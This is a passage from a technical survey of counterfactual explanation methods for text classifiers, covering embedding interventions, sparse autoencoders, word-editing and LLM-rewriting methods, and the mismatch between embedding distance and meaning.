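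$$h^{\pm} = h_N \pm \alpha \sum_i |c_i|\, w_i.$$

The plus sign places the word on the "inside" of all eight separating planes, and the minus sign places it on the "outside". A coordinate on the wrong side changes sign, and $\alpha$, here 4, makes the shift larger.

Shifting the vector so that BERT's later layers process the verb as if it were inside the clause should make the verb wrongly agree with "officers". This shift raised the probability of an error from about 8% by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite shift lowered it by at most 2 points, because there were few errors to correct. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, it lowered the probability by up to 16 points. Shifts along random directions produced no such pattern. Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but the intervention had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues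 warn that a null result from a linear method may also mean that the method missed a nonlinear encoding.

Given these studies, a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If changing the gender part of a vector changes the decision, the classifier uses something in that part. If the decision stays the same, the classifier may still be using another copy of the gender information that the intervention missed.

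A positive result can also mislead if the intervention damages other information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using separately trained probes. They changed whether BERT's vectors encoded a singular or plural subject, then scored how completely the change took effect and how well the vectors preserved the grammatical number of another noun in the sentence, with 1 as a perfect score on each measure. In BERT's final layer, AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for preservation. Gradient methods scored 0.73 to 0.89 for completeness and only about 0.4 for preservation, though they were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9. Methods that erase the subject's number scored highest for preservation (0.78) but only about 0.3 for completeness.

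Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure performs poorly because every English noun has number, so the erased vector corresponds to no possible sentence. This is a problem for the argument that vectors are useful precisely where no wording exists. Neither the model nor the probes were trained on vectors without a matching text, so it is hard to tell whether their responses to such vectors mean anything.

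### Reading the difference between two vectors

In the methods so far, a person picks the concept and then changes the vector. One can also search for a counterfactual embedding $z'$ without choosing a concept, then try to interpret the difference $\delta = z' - z$.

This works only if $\delta$ contains something specific to the text. With a linear head and ordinary distance it doesn't, because the search always moves straight against the weights $w$, as in the two-dimensional example. Two reviews with nothing in common then have parallel difference vectors, which describe the head rather than either review. A nonlinear head, or a search constrained to stay near the vectors of real texts, can give each text its own direction.

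The simplest way to read $\delta$ is to project it on directions with known meanings. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) describes how to make one: embed example sentences from both extremes of a concept, subtract the average of the negative ones from that of the positive ones, and scale the result to length 1. The dot product of this direction $v$ with a sentence embedding is the sentence's score. Since

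$$\delta \cdot v = z' \cdot v - z \cdot v,$$

the same direction also measures how far the counterfactual has moved on that concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) builds directions inside a language model from 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, with varied sentence structures so that the direction doesn't depend on one of them. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scores sentences about companies' environmental and social conduct by the angle between their vectors and five concept directions.

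Named directions often overlap. If the directions for good food and good service have a cosine of 0.6, a step of length 1 along "food" also has a component of 0.6 along "service", and a reader will think that both changed. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) addresses a related problem by placing several learned directions on common reference axes, which makes their coordinates comparable.

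Listing texts that lie along $\delta$ requires no named concepts. *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD* (2026) applies a method of this kind, the Supervised Semantic Differential, to directions obtained by regressing an outcome, such as an attitude score, on text vectors. The method finds the nearest neighbours at each end of the direction, clusters them, and prints snippets of original text that match each cluster. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) extends the method in a study of racial identity and hate speech. One could use $\delta$ in place of the regression's direction, but the person would then have to work out what the snippets at one end share, and the snippets would differ in many irrelevant ways, as nearest neighbours do.

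Lemberger and Saillenfest tried a version of this with single words. They swapped the gender in a word's vector and looked up the nearest other word. "Bridesmaids" became "groomsmen" and "cufflinks" became "earrings", but "feminist" became "marxist".

The third tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a vector into many features, of which only a few are active for any text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. The list of feature values $h$ is much longer than the vector $x$ itself, and training minimises the error of the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ plus an L1 penalty like the one in CLOSS:

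$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The penalty keeps most features at zero, and researchers hope that each nonzero feature will represent a recognisable concept. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of SimLM, a text-search model. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) is closer to the present problem because it introduces SAEfarer, a tool for inspecting text classifiers. For a news-topic classifier, SAEfarer shows a feature that responds to sports statistics, snippets that activate the feature, and how the predicted probabilities vary with its strength.

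To split $\delta$ into features, one would encode $z$ and $z'$ separately and subtract the feature values, because the encoder isn't linear. With a linear head, the effect of each feature follows directly. If $d_j$ is the decoder's direction for feature $j$, the change in score is

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_j (h'_j - h_j)\, w \cdot d_j + \text{remainder}.$$

The remainder comes from what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it could be large if the counterfactual embedding is unlike that of any real text. A short explanation also requires that few features change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures this for images with a score that is 1 if only one coordinate changes and 0 if all change equally.

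Ranking features by how strongly they accompany an outcome doesn't reliably show how much each one affects it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed a language model's probability for the word "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The formula above avoids this mistake for a linear head because it includes the weights $w$. With any other head, one has to undo each feature's change and rerun the head.

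### Chosen concepts and unexpected reasons

Critics object that measuring the effect of a chosen concept is a different task from finding out why a classifier made a decision. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that one limit of causal probing is that researchers must choose which properties to study before they run any experiments. By contrast, CLOSS's word substitutions showed that a classifier relied on words shared by the question and the passage. A researcher measuring the effect of topic or tone would have missed this.

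Lemberger and Saillenfest's case rests largely on audits, where the concept is known from the start. An auditor checking for racial bias, for example, needs to know which groups the classifier disadvantages and in which decisions. Replacing one value of the concept at a time shows this, whereas erasing the concept shows only its overall effect.

*Position* (2025) proposes sparse autoencoders for finding unknown reasons. It concedes that they may do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known, but argues that this doesn't count against using them to discover concepts nobody had listed, including ones that bias a model's output. An auditor could take candidate concepts from the autoencoder and test each by intervention. This partly answers the objection, but the features come without names, so somebody has to read the texts that activate a feature and decide what they have in common,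 and two readers may disagree.

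## Editing the words directly instead of searching embeddings

If the explanation must be a text, a search can edit the original directly, run each edited version through the full classifier, and stop when the class changes. Every candidate is readable, and the returned text has already passed the re-encoding check because the classifier was run on the text itself. The reader can see exactly what changed, such as "best" becoming "worst", and doesn't have to work out which changes affected the classification and which were a decoder's mistakes.

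Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023) also argue, in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, that using a network to move texts through a latent space amounts to explaining one black box with another, because the network is about as hard to understand as the classifier.

### Transparent and opaque methods

Delaunay and colleagues call a method *transparent* if it adds, removes or replaces words in the text itself. An *opaque* method computes

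$$x' = g^{-1}\big(g(x) + \varepsilon\big),$$

where $g$ turns the text into a latent vector, $\varepsilon$ is the shift and $g^{-1}$ is the decoder. They place existing methods on a scale between these extremes.

| Group | How the method changes the text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully transparent | Edits words by rules a person can follow | SEDC, Growing Net |
| Partly transparent | Edits words, with a network's help in choosing replacements | MiCE, Growing Language |
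| Partly opaque | Works in a latent space, under a readable instruction | Polyjuice, GYC |
| Fully opaque | Works in a latent space, with no readable instruction | xSPELLS, CounterfactualGAN |

SEDC is Martens and Provost's word-removal method. Delaunay and colleagues built the other two, Growing Net and Growing Language. Growing Net looks up each word's synonyms, antonyms, and broader and narrower terms in WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning. It makes 2,000 copies of the text, replaces one random word in each with one of these terms, and runs the classifier on all of them. If no copy changes class, it replaces two words per copy, then three, and so on. Growing Language works the same way but finds replacements with similar word vectors.

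The researchers explained 100 texts from each of three collections: news headlines (real or fake), phone messages (spam or not) and sentences from film reviews. The classifiers were a random forest, a small neural network and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Growing Net stayed relatively close to the original texts, both in words changed and in the distance between sentence embeddings, while xSPELLS changed them most. The methods that edit words directly also changed the class more often than the latent methods in most settings, though not on spam. For "This is one of Polanski's best films", CounterfactualGAN returned "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all", SEDC returned "This is one of MASK MASK MASK", and Growing Language changed "best" to "worst". Growing Net took 1 to 11 seconds per text and xSPELLS took 16 to 219. CounterfactualGAN took about a second, but it first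 needed one to two hours of training for each collection.

This is good evidence against xSPELLS and CounterfactualGAN, but weaker evidence against latent search in general. The texts averaged only 12 to 21 words, so a single adjective often determines the sentiment. Delaunay and colleagues left out MiCE because it takes too much computation, so the comparison lacked the strongest word editor of the time. Their fluency measure, the loss of a GPT model, is also questionable because it ranked CounterfactualGAN's outputs as the most plausible. Either the Polanski sentence is unrepresentative or the measure gives good scores to some obvious nonsense.

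Whether a counterfactual is valid doesn't depend on how a method found it, and the objection in principle rests on confusing the two questions. Anyone can run the classifier on "This is one of Polanski's worst films" and see the result without knowing how the search arrived at "worst". The search's opacity matters more to a reader who wants to know why it produced this counterfactual and not another, or what it never tried.

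Transparent methods involve such choices too. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) extend word removal to prompts. They look for the parts of a prompt that lead a language model to produce a certain kind of output, such as toxic text, as judged by a separate classifier. They stress that the explanations depend on how combinations of words are searched and what replaces the removed words. They mostly use underscores as replacements, because deleting a word would leave no sign that anything had been there. Since the same prompt can produce different outputs, they suggest measuring how an edit changes the probability of a toxic one.

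### Searching over edits

Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, present TCE-SEARCH, a program that starts from the original text and moves to neighbouring texts one edit at a time. It searches for the text closest to the original that the classifier assigns to the target class with a probability above a threshold $\tau$. The user chooses how to measure closeness: by the number of words changed, the distance between sentence embeddings, or the difference in grammatical structure.

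The program can hide a word and generate replacements with a copy of DistilBERT trained on texts of the target class. It can insert a word in the same way, or delete one. It can also replace a word with one of ten that have the same part of speech and are unusually common in the target class. For sentiment, it can replace words with their antonyms from WordNet. The program then scores every candidate with GPT-2 and discards those with a language-model loss more than 1.5 times the original's.

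To choose which text to edit next, TCE-SEARCH picks the one with the lowest value of

$$(1-w)\, d(x,t) + w\, \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\tau - p(t)}{\tau}\right\}.$$

Here $d(x,t)$ is the distance of candidate $t$ from the original and $p(t)$ is its probability of belonging to the target class. Suppose $\tau = 0.5$. Candidate A has a distance of 0.1 and a probability of 0.2, while candidate B has a distance of 0.4 and a probability of 0.45. The second term is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. The first run uses $w = 1$, which ignores distance, so the program continues from B and probably finds a counterfactual quickly. It then halves $w$ and searches again. At $w = 0.5$, B still has the lower score, 0.25 against 0.35. At $w = 0.25$, A has the lower score, 0.225 against 0.325, so the search now favors small edits.

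The search continues until the user stops it or time runs out, and the program then returns the closest counterfactual found so far. It always has one to return because it starts by retrieving the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training text in the target class. If the search finds nothing closer, the program returns that text, which is a review written by someone else.

In the experiments, the program could make up to 2,000 calls to its language models per text. It changed "dull" to "entertaining" in "this beautifully animated epic is never dull". On texts of up to 256 words, its counterfactuals were closer to the originals on average than MiCE's in sentence embeddings and grammatical structure, on all four datasets. Measured in words, MiCE's were closer on Yelp reviews (0.27 of the original's length, against 0.56) and on Amazon reviews. Gilo and Markovitch gave every method the same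 fallback, so these averages include both small edits and replacements of the whole text.

The word banks helped keep the edits small. Without them, the average share of words changed rose on all eight datasets, for example from 0.27 to 0.46 for film plots sorted by genre. Removing the antonyms made no significant difference. The method builds the banks from the labelled training data and uses the classifier only to score the candidates, so a word typical of horror plots may not affect the classifier's prediction.

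### Masking and refilling

Trying replacements for every word wastes effort on words that don't affect the prediction. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use the classifier's gradient to decide where to edit and a language model to decide what to write there. For each token, they calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to the token's embedding and add up the absolute values of its components. A large sum means the score is sensitive to that token. Unlike CLOSS, MiCE never moves the embedding.

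The language model is T5, which can fill gaps of any length. Ross and colleagues hide the most sensitive 20% to 55% of the tokens in each training text, write the text's label in front, and train T5 to restore them. This teaches T5 which words go with which label. To explain a prediction, MiCE hides sensitive tokens in the new text but writes the *target* label in front, so that T5 fills the gaps with words suited to the other class.

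MiCE draws 15 versions for each amount of hidden text and has the classifier score them. It uses binary search to look for the smallest amount that still changes the class. If no version succeeds, MiCE edits the three most promising ones again, for up to three rounds. In one example, a model had to work out from a letter how Ann and her children would travel to Linda's home. It answered "by train" because Linda promised to meet them "at the train station". MiCE changed that phrase to "your home on foot", and the answer became "on foot".

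Ross and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. On IMDB film reviews, every version changed the class at least 99.4% of the time, but the edits differed greatly in size.

| Version of MiCE | Words changed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 17.3% |
| Random tokens hidden | 25.7% |
| T5 without extra training | 36.0% |
| No labels in front of the texts | 36.9% |

If the search may rewrite a third of the review, almost any refilling will eventually flip a sentiment classifier. Using the gradient and the labels makes the edits smaller. Even an edit of 17% changes about 40 tokens in a review of average length (230 tokens), and a reader may struggle to say which of them mattered. Each explanation took about 15 seconds to generate.

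The training labels could be either the true ones or the classifier's own predictions, and the choice hardly affected the results. The two sets of labels are almost the same, since the classifier is right 95.9% of the time. T5 therefore learns little about the classifier's peculiarities from the classifier's labels, and mostly learns how people write positive and negative reviews.

Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023) present RELITC in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*. The method masks the words most relevant to the prediction, and a masked language model fills the gaps to suit the target class. The researchers report that across four datasets it preserves the original text's content better than earlier methods, with competitive fluency. Refilling masked words has become a standard technique and recurs throughout the methods catalogued in *A Survey on Natural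 Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024).

### Having a language model rewrite the text

A language model can also write the whole counterfactual at once. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues released an early system of this kind, Polyjuice, in 2021. They trained GPT-2 on existing counterfactuals so that users can request a type of change, such as a negation, a different quantity or an inserted phrase. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues point out in *TIGTEC* (2023) that Polyjuice writes its texts independently of the classifier and isn't required to change the class. In their test on IMDB, it changed 72% of the words, compared with 18% for MiCE. It also needs ready-made counterfactuals for training, which most classification tasks don't have.

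Larger models can make these edits from a prompt alone. One prompt in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) gives the model two sentences, the current relation between them (such as entailment), and an instruction to change that relation. The model must first find the "causal words", which are the words most likely to change the relation if replaced, and then choose replacements. The prompt doesn't mention a classifier, so the model has to pick the causal words using what it has learned about English.

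Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FITCF*, found that when they had Llama3-8B list the important words in news items, 64.5% of its lists included words that weren't in the text. They therefore get the important words from a BERT classifier instead, using standard attribution methods such as LIME, and put them in the prompt. Their full method, FitCF, also adds example counterfactuals to the prompt. To make these, it groups the dataset by sentence embedding, picks typical texts from each group and has the language model write counterfactuals for them. It keeps only those that change BERT's prediction.

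The examples mattered most. With Qwen2.5-72B on news topics, using five examples instead of ten lowered the flip rate by 25 to 64 percentage points, depending on the attribution method. Leaving out BERT's important words lowered it by 2 to 5 points with three of the four methods and by 36 points with the fourth.

It is less clear which model's prediction FitCF explains. BERT supplies the important words and checks the examples, but the language model that wrote a counterfactual also classifies it in the final evaluation. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that the counterfactuals would change BERT's prediction.

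### Models that explain their own predictions

This ambiguity disappears when one model is meant to play both roles. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a model classifies a text, edits the text so that its own answer should change, and then classifies the edited version. The study tests ten open models from 2024, four from the LLaMA-3 family and six from Qwen-2.5, on film reviews and on e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In both datasets, people have marked the words that justify the correct label, so the researchers also calculated what share of each model's edits fell on those words.

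The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three ways of prompting. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task and models | Flip rate, smallest to largest | Edits within human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LLaMA-3 (1 to 70) | 4.2% → 89.3% | 33.4% → 50.0% |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5 (1.5 to 72) | 12.4% → 87.3% | 29.8% → 58.5% |
| e-SNLI, LLaMA-3 (1 to 70) | 19.8% → 88.5% | 25.7% → 50.5% |
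| e-SNLI, Qwen-2.5 (1.5 to 72) | 51.4% → 93.6% | 34.1% → 49.8% |

On average, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate. Larger models also edited more of the words that people had marked, but even the largest made roughly half of their edits elsewhere. Size had little effect on how close the edited texts stayed to the originals. (The trend with size doesn't extend to every setting. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, Llama3-8B changed its own answers on news topics far more often than the much larger Qwen models.)

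The first of the three prompts had the model edit the text in a new conversation that included only the original label. The second kept the model's earlier answer in the conversation, and it gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. The third had the model list the words that had caused its answer, then change only those. This usually produced smaller edits and more agreement with the human evidence.

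The researchers conclude that listing the words first makes explanations look better but lowers their faithfulness, which they measure by flip rate. Their figures only partly support this. The flip rate was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations, though it was lower for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. The printed e-SNLI prompt also appears to reverse the inference. It gives the paragraph "An animal is running outside" and has the model judge whether "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from it. The printed answer is "yes", although the inference works only in the opposite direction. If the experiments used the same order, the e-SNLI results are hard to interpret.

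The term "faithfulness" also overstates what the flip rate measures. A model can change its own verdict by reversing every judgement in a review, as in the rewrite about the "dull, predictable" film, regardless of which words the verdict depended on.

### What a search over words can miss

The most obvious weakness of direct editing is the number of possible edits. With 50 candidate words per position, a text of 20 words has 1,000 one-word edits, 475,000 two-word edits and about 143 million three-word edits. A text of 200 words has almost 50 million two-word edits alone. In embedding space, by contrast, a single pass gives a gradient for moving all the positions together. Methods that edit words therefore search only a few positions or candidates, and they may miss the smallest counterfactual without any sign of it.

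A search over single words also tends to miss rephrasings. The invented sentence "I expected to hate this film, and I was wrong" becomes negative if "hate" is replaced with "love". Turning it into "I hated this film, as I expected to", which is also negative, requires reordering. The steps in between are ungrammatical, so a fluency filter like the one in TCE-SEARCH would probably reject them. MiCE can rewrite longer passages, and a prompted model can restructure the whole text. Neither offers an obvious way to change a property that is spread across a text, like the subtle signs of gender in the biographies that Avitan and colleagues altered.

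Prompted language models write the most natural rephrasings, but they may do so without any input from the classifier. Running the classifier on the finished text only partly fixes this, because it doesn't affect which edits the language model makes. If the classifier relies on an odd cue, such as the word overlap that CLOSS revealed, nothing directs the language model to change that cue.

### Editors that use embeddings

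Many methods that edit words directly still use embeddings. Growing Language chooses replacements by their word vectors, although Delaunay and colleagues count it as partly transparent. TCE-SEARCH uses word vectors to identify which parts of speech distinguish the classes, and FitCF uses sentence embeddings to select its examples. Conversely, CLOSS starts by optimising embeddings and ends with a search over real words.

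TIGTEC, the method of Bhan and colleagues, makes the mixture explicit. It ranks the words by their importance to the prediction, using either the classifier's attention weights or SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that needs no access to the classifier's insides. It hides an important word, takes the 50 replacements that a masked language model considers most likely, and scores each resulting text $x'$ by

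$$\text{cost}(x') = -p(x') + \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(e, e')\big).$$

Here $p(x')$ is the probability of the target class, and $e$ and $e'$ are the sentence embeddings of the original and edited texts. The program continues from the text with the lowest cost and accepts a counterfactual once $p(x')$ passes a safety threshold, which is 65% for two classes. When it used attention weights to choose words, it changed 4.2% of the words in short IMDB reviews, compared with 2.3% for CLOSS. In a separate test, choosing words at random roughly doubled the share of words changed.

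The distance affects the search less than one would expect from the formula. Bhan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3. If one candidate has a similarity of 0.95 to the original and another 0.85, their weighted distances differ by only 0.015, so TIGTEC prefers the less similar text if its target probability is more than 1.5 percentage points higher. The edits probably stay small mainly because TIGTEC changes one word at a time.

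Bhan and colleagues measure similarity with a separate, general-purpose encoder. They considered the classifier's own sentence embedding, but warn that a sentiment classifier will place two reviews with the same verdict close together even if they discuss different things. Poché and colleagues favour the model's own embedding space for retrieving real neighbours because of that same property.

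## Does distance in embedding space match what readers call a small change?

A program that retrieves the nearest real review, or takes the shortest step across a decision boundary, relies on distances between vectors to keep the counterfactual close to the original. Readers judge closeness by how many words have changed and how much the meaning has changed, and vector distance might track either of these or neither. The two often differ. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" differ by one word but contradict each other, while a good paraphrase may share almost no words with its original. A counterfactual explanation should change few words, and only the part of the meaning that the decision depended on.

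### How near the nearest text is

Distance concentration, in which random points are all nearly the same distance apart, probably hampers xSPELLS. Suppose two points have 768 coordinates each, as BERT's vectors do, and every coordinate is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The squared difference in each coordinate averages 2 and has a variance of 8. Over 768 coordinates, the sum averages 1,536, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8 \times 768} \approx 78$. The distance is the square root of this sum, so it averages about 39.2, with a standard deviation of about $78 / (2 \times 39.2) \approx 1$.

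In two dimensions the standard deviation is almost the same (0.93), but the average distance is only 1.8, so some points are many times closer than others. Among 100,000 random points in two dimensions, the nearest to a typical point is less than 0.01 away. In 768 dimensions the nearest is about 35 away and the farthest about 43, so the nearest point is only about 10% closer than an average one.

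Real embeddings are less extreme because they vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) link the uneven spread of these vectors to a few dominant directions, which lower the effective number of dimensions. If the variation were spread evenly over 20 directions, the average distance would be 6.3, still with a standard deviation of about 1. The nearest of 100,000 points would then be at about 2.8, less than half the average. Concentration is therefore a good reason to compare the nearest and average distances in the corpus being used, but it doesn't prove that neighbours are meaningless.

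(The raw number of coordinates matters more for methods that divide up the whole space. Becker, Burkart and colleagues, in *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, halve every dimension at each split, which produces $2^D$ regions for $D$ dimensions. Their method becomes impractical at around 12 to 15 dimensions. Gradient search follows a single path and avoids this cost.)

### Hubs

A hub is a point that is a near neighbour of many others. Hubs arise because a point slightly closer to the centre of the data is also slightly closer on average to the other points, and in high dimensions that small difference is enough to make it a hub. In the 768-dimensional example, a typical point lies 27.7 from the centre and has an average distance of 39.2 from the others. For a point 26.3 from the centre, the average distance is 38.2. That difference is one standard deviation of the distances,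 so among 100,000 points this one will be the nearest neighbour of another point more than a hundred times as often as a typical point.

In a collection of reviews, a hub might be a bland complaint that is the nearest negative text to many unrelated positive reviews. It would be a valid counterfactual for each of them, but it would show readers little about the review they were trying to understand. Counting how often a search returns each stored text is an easy way to find hubs. Hubs should be weaker in embeddings that vary along few directions, because distances between texts differ more there.

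### Vectors crowded into a cone

Transformer embeddings often crowd into a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions equally, a property called anisotropy. Even unrelated texts then have a high cosine similarity. If 768-dimensional embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the cosines of unrelated texts would mostly lie within a few hundredths of zero. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) found that the popular encoder e5-base gave 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard test set a cosine of at least 0.8. People rated only 24.5% of these pairs at least 0.8 for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

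Embeddings are anisotropic when they spread unevenly across directions, and researchers disagree about how general this is. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports anisotropy in models that read single characters and in models for images and audio, and links it to the attention mechanism itself. But Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, find that embeddings in the large Pythia language models do spread evenly.

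Researchers also disagree about how much harm the uneven spread of embeddings does. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) cites evidence that embeddings can be evenly spread within small neighbourhoods even when the whole set isn't, and that correcting the overall unevenness brought no significant gains on practical tasks. Bernas and colleagues add that a perfectly even spread isn't always compatible with clustered vectors, and that some earlier conclusions rest on unreliable measures.

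Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "anisotropy" for two different things. Many measure it by the average cosine, while *IsoScore* (2021) proposes a score that is roughly the share of dimensions the points use evenly. If we add the same vector, twice as long as a typical embedding, to each of the random points above, the average cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. The distances between the points stay the same, and subtracting the mean vector undoes the change. A few dominant directions are a more lasting problem, because they account for most of the distance and remain after the subtraction.

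Anisotropy also makes a single similarity value hard to interpret. In Tacheny's comparison of six encoders, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 under one encoder and 0.19 under another. The encoders were much better at ranking pairs, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 against the human ratings. So a reported similarity of 0.95 between originals and counterfactuals means little without the encoder's usual range. The weight on distance in a search like TIGTEC's may likewise have almost no effect if the encoder's cosines all lie in a narrow band.

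Two encoders also disagreed about which of two pairs of texts was more similar in 8% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the encoders, so changing the encoder will sometimes change the nearest neighbour.

### Euclidean or cosine distance

Changing the metric can also change which text the search returns. In the two-dimensional example from the start of the report, the original text is at (1, 0.5) and the score is $2z_1 - z_2 + 0.5$. Suppose the corpus contains two negative reviews, at (0.1, 0.8) and (1.5, 3.6), which both score −0.1. A Euclidean search returns the first, because it is 0.95 from the original and the second is 3.14 away. A cosine search returns the second, whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the first.

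Cosine considers only direction and ignores length. If an encoder scales all its vectors to length 1, the two metrics give the same ranking, because then

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a, b).$$

However, a classifier's head often takes vectors of any length, and length can affect the class. Halving the vector (1.5, 3.6) gives (0.75, 1.8), which has a score of +0.2. The cosine between the two vectors is 1, the highest possible value, yet the head assigns them to different classes. Euclidean distance is the safer choice for such a head.

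### Negated sentences and changed numbers

Neither metric helps if the encoder gives little weight to words that change the meaning, such as "not". *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People rated the paraphrase as almost identical in meaning to the original (0.96 out of 1). Yet eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One of the eight gave a cosine of 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

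The pattern is weaker across the whole benchmark. In 52% of the sentence pairs that people rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negated sentence was closer to the original than the other sentence was. This happened in about 23% of the pairs rated above 0.8.

Negation can have even less effect on the embedding of a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about research grants with a copy that adds only the words "very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of the two raises it to 0.98. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compares negation with a change of topic in models that match descriptions to audio. In one model, negating a description changed its vector only about an eighth as much as naming a different sound did.

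These comparisons partly reflect word overlap, since a negated sentence keeps nearly all its words and a paraphrase replaces many. Frias (2026) held the overlap equal in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, using a small, self-made corpus. In 29 of 36 comparisons, reversing a sentence's meaning moved the embedding more than paraphrasing the sentence did.

There is evidently no general rule for how far a "not" moves an embedding. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) control for overlap by inserting a single word at a random place, either "not" or an article such as "the". On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, a Dutch version of BERT separated the two kinds of insertion almost perfectly. With the older fastText vectors, "not" changed the embedding less than an article did. Random insertion often breaks the grammar, which may explain some of these effects.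 *PSF-Med* (2026) finds the opposite problem in a clinical version of BERT, which placed rewordings that involve negation farther from the original question than other rewordings, even where the clinical meaning was the same.

Mismatches between embedding distance and meaning are harder to excuse for numbers, because the distance between two numbers is objective. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, embedded phrases such as "5 meters" with 24 models and checked whether closer quantities had more similar vectors. On average, the models correctly identified which of two quantities was closer to a third in 68% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 75%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

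In two widely used embedding models, "2.5 metres" was more similar to "7.5 metres" than to "3 metres", apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike as strings. Learning new weights for the coordinates helped only a little, so the problem isn't just how cosine similarity combines them. A counterfactual search that relies on such an encoder could present a change from 2.5 to 7.5 litres as smaller than a change from 2.5 to 3 litres.

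*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well embeddings capture numbers inside sentences. For example, the embedding of the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to that of an answer mentioning a 20% stake than to that of an answer mentioning 5%. Across thirteen models, the right answer was closer 54% of the time on average, barely above chance.

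Negated sentences lie close to the originals in embedding space, which is appropriate for counterfactuals. Changing "The horse is white" to "The horse is not white" is a small edit, and a search for a minimal change should find it. But harmless rewordings lie far from the original, so the search can penalise a text that differs only in style more heavily than one that reverses the meaning.

A classifier can also give very different outputs for two texts whose embeddings are close. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds that in the text embeddings of an image-text model, adding "not" shifts the vector by 31% of its length, in fairly similar directions for different concepts. A classifier head can weight such a direction heavily even if it contributes little to the distance. Gat and colleagues' learned space is meant to correct the distance itself, but only for the concepts on its list.

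### The shortest path as an adversarial perturbation

A classifier's head can also put a large weight on a direction that has no meaning for a reader. A search that minimises distance moves in the direction in which the score changes fastest, and real texts may hardly differ in that direction. In an invented example, reviews differ in sentiment along the first coordinate, $z_1$, with a standard deviation of 1, and hardly differ along the second, $z_2$, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The head's score is $z_1 + 5z_2$, and the review to be explained is at (2, 0), so its score is 2.

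Lowering the sentiment by two units would bring this review to the boundary. The shortest path goes in the direction opposite to the weight vector and ends at (1.92, −0.38), a distance of only 0.39. The sentiment has barely changed, but the second coordinate has moved by 38 standard deviations, far beyond any real review. This is an adversarial perturbation, which exploits the head's sensitivity to one direction and leaves the review's meaning unchanged.

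The same can happen with readable text. *perturber* (2026) lists small accidental edits to science questions, such as a typo or a doubled space, that changed a language model's answer from right to wrong. A separate model had judged each edited question equivalent in meaning to the original. These edits are very good counterfactuals if we count only changed words or characters, and each one correctly shows that the model is fragile. But a meaningful counterfactual has to change something that a reader could recognise as a reason for the model's answer, and a doubled space doesn't show which part of the question mattered.

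Testing a classifier's accuracy won't reveal this sensitivity, because two heads with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different counterfactual embeddings. In the invented example, the second coordinate typically changes a real review's score by only about 0.05, so a head with the score $z_1$ alone would classify almost every review the same way as the original head. For that head, the shortest path is 2 units long and changes only sentiment.

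### Same accuracy, different counterfactuals

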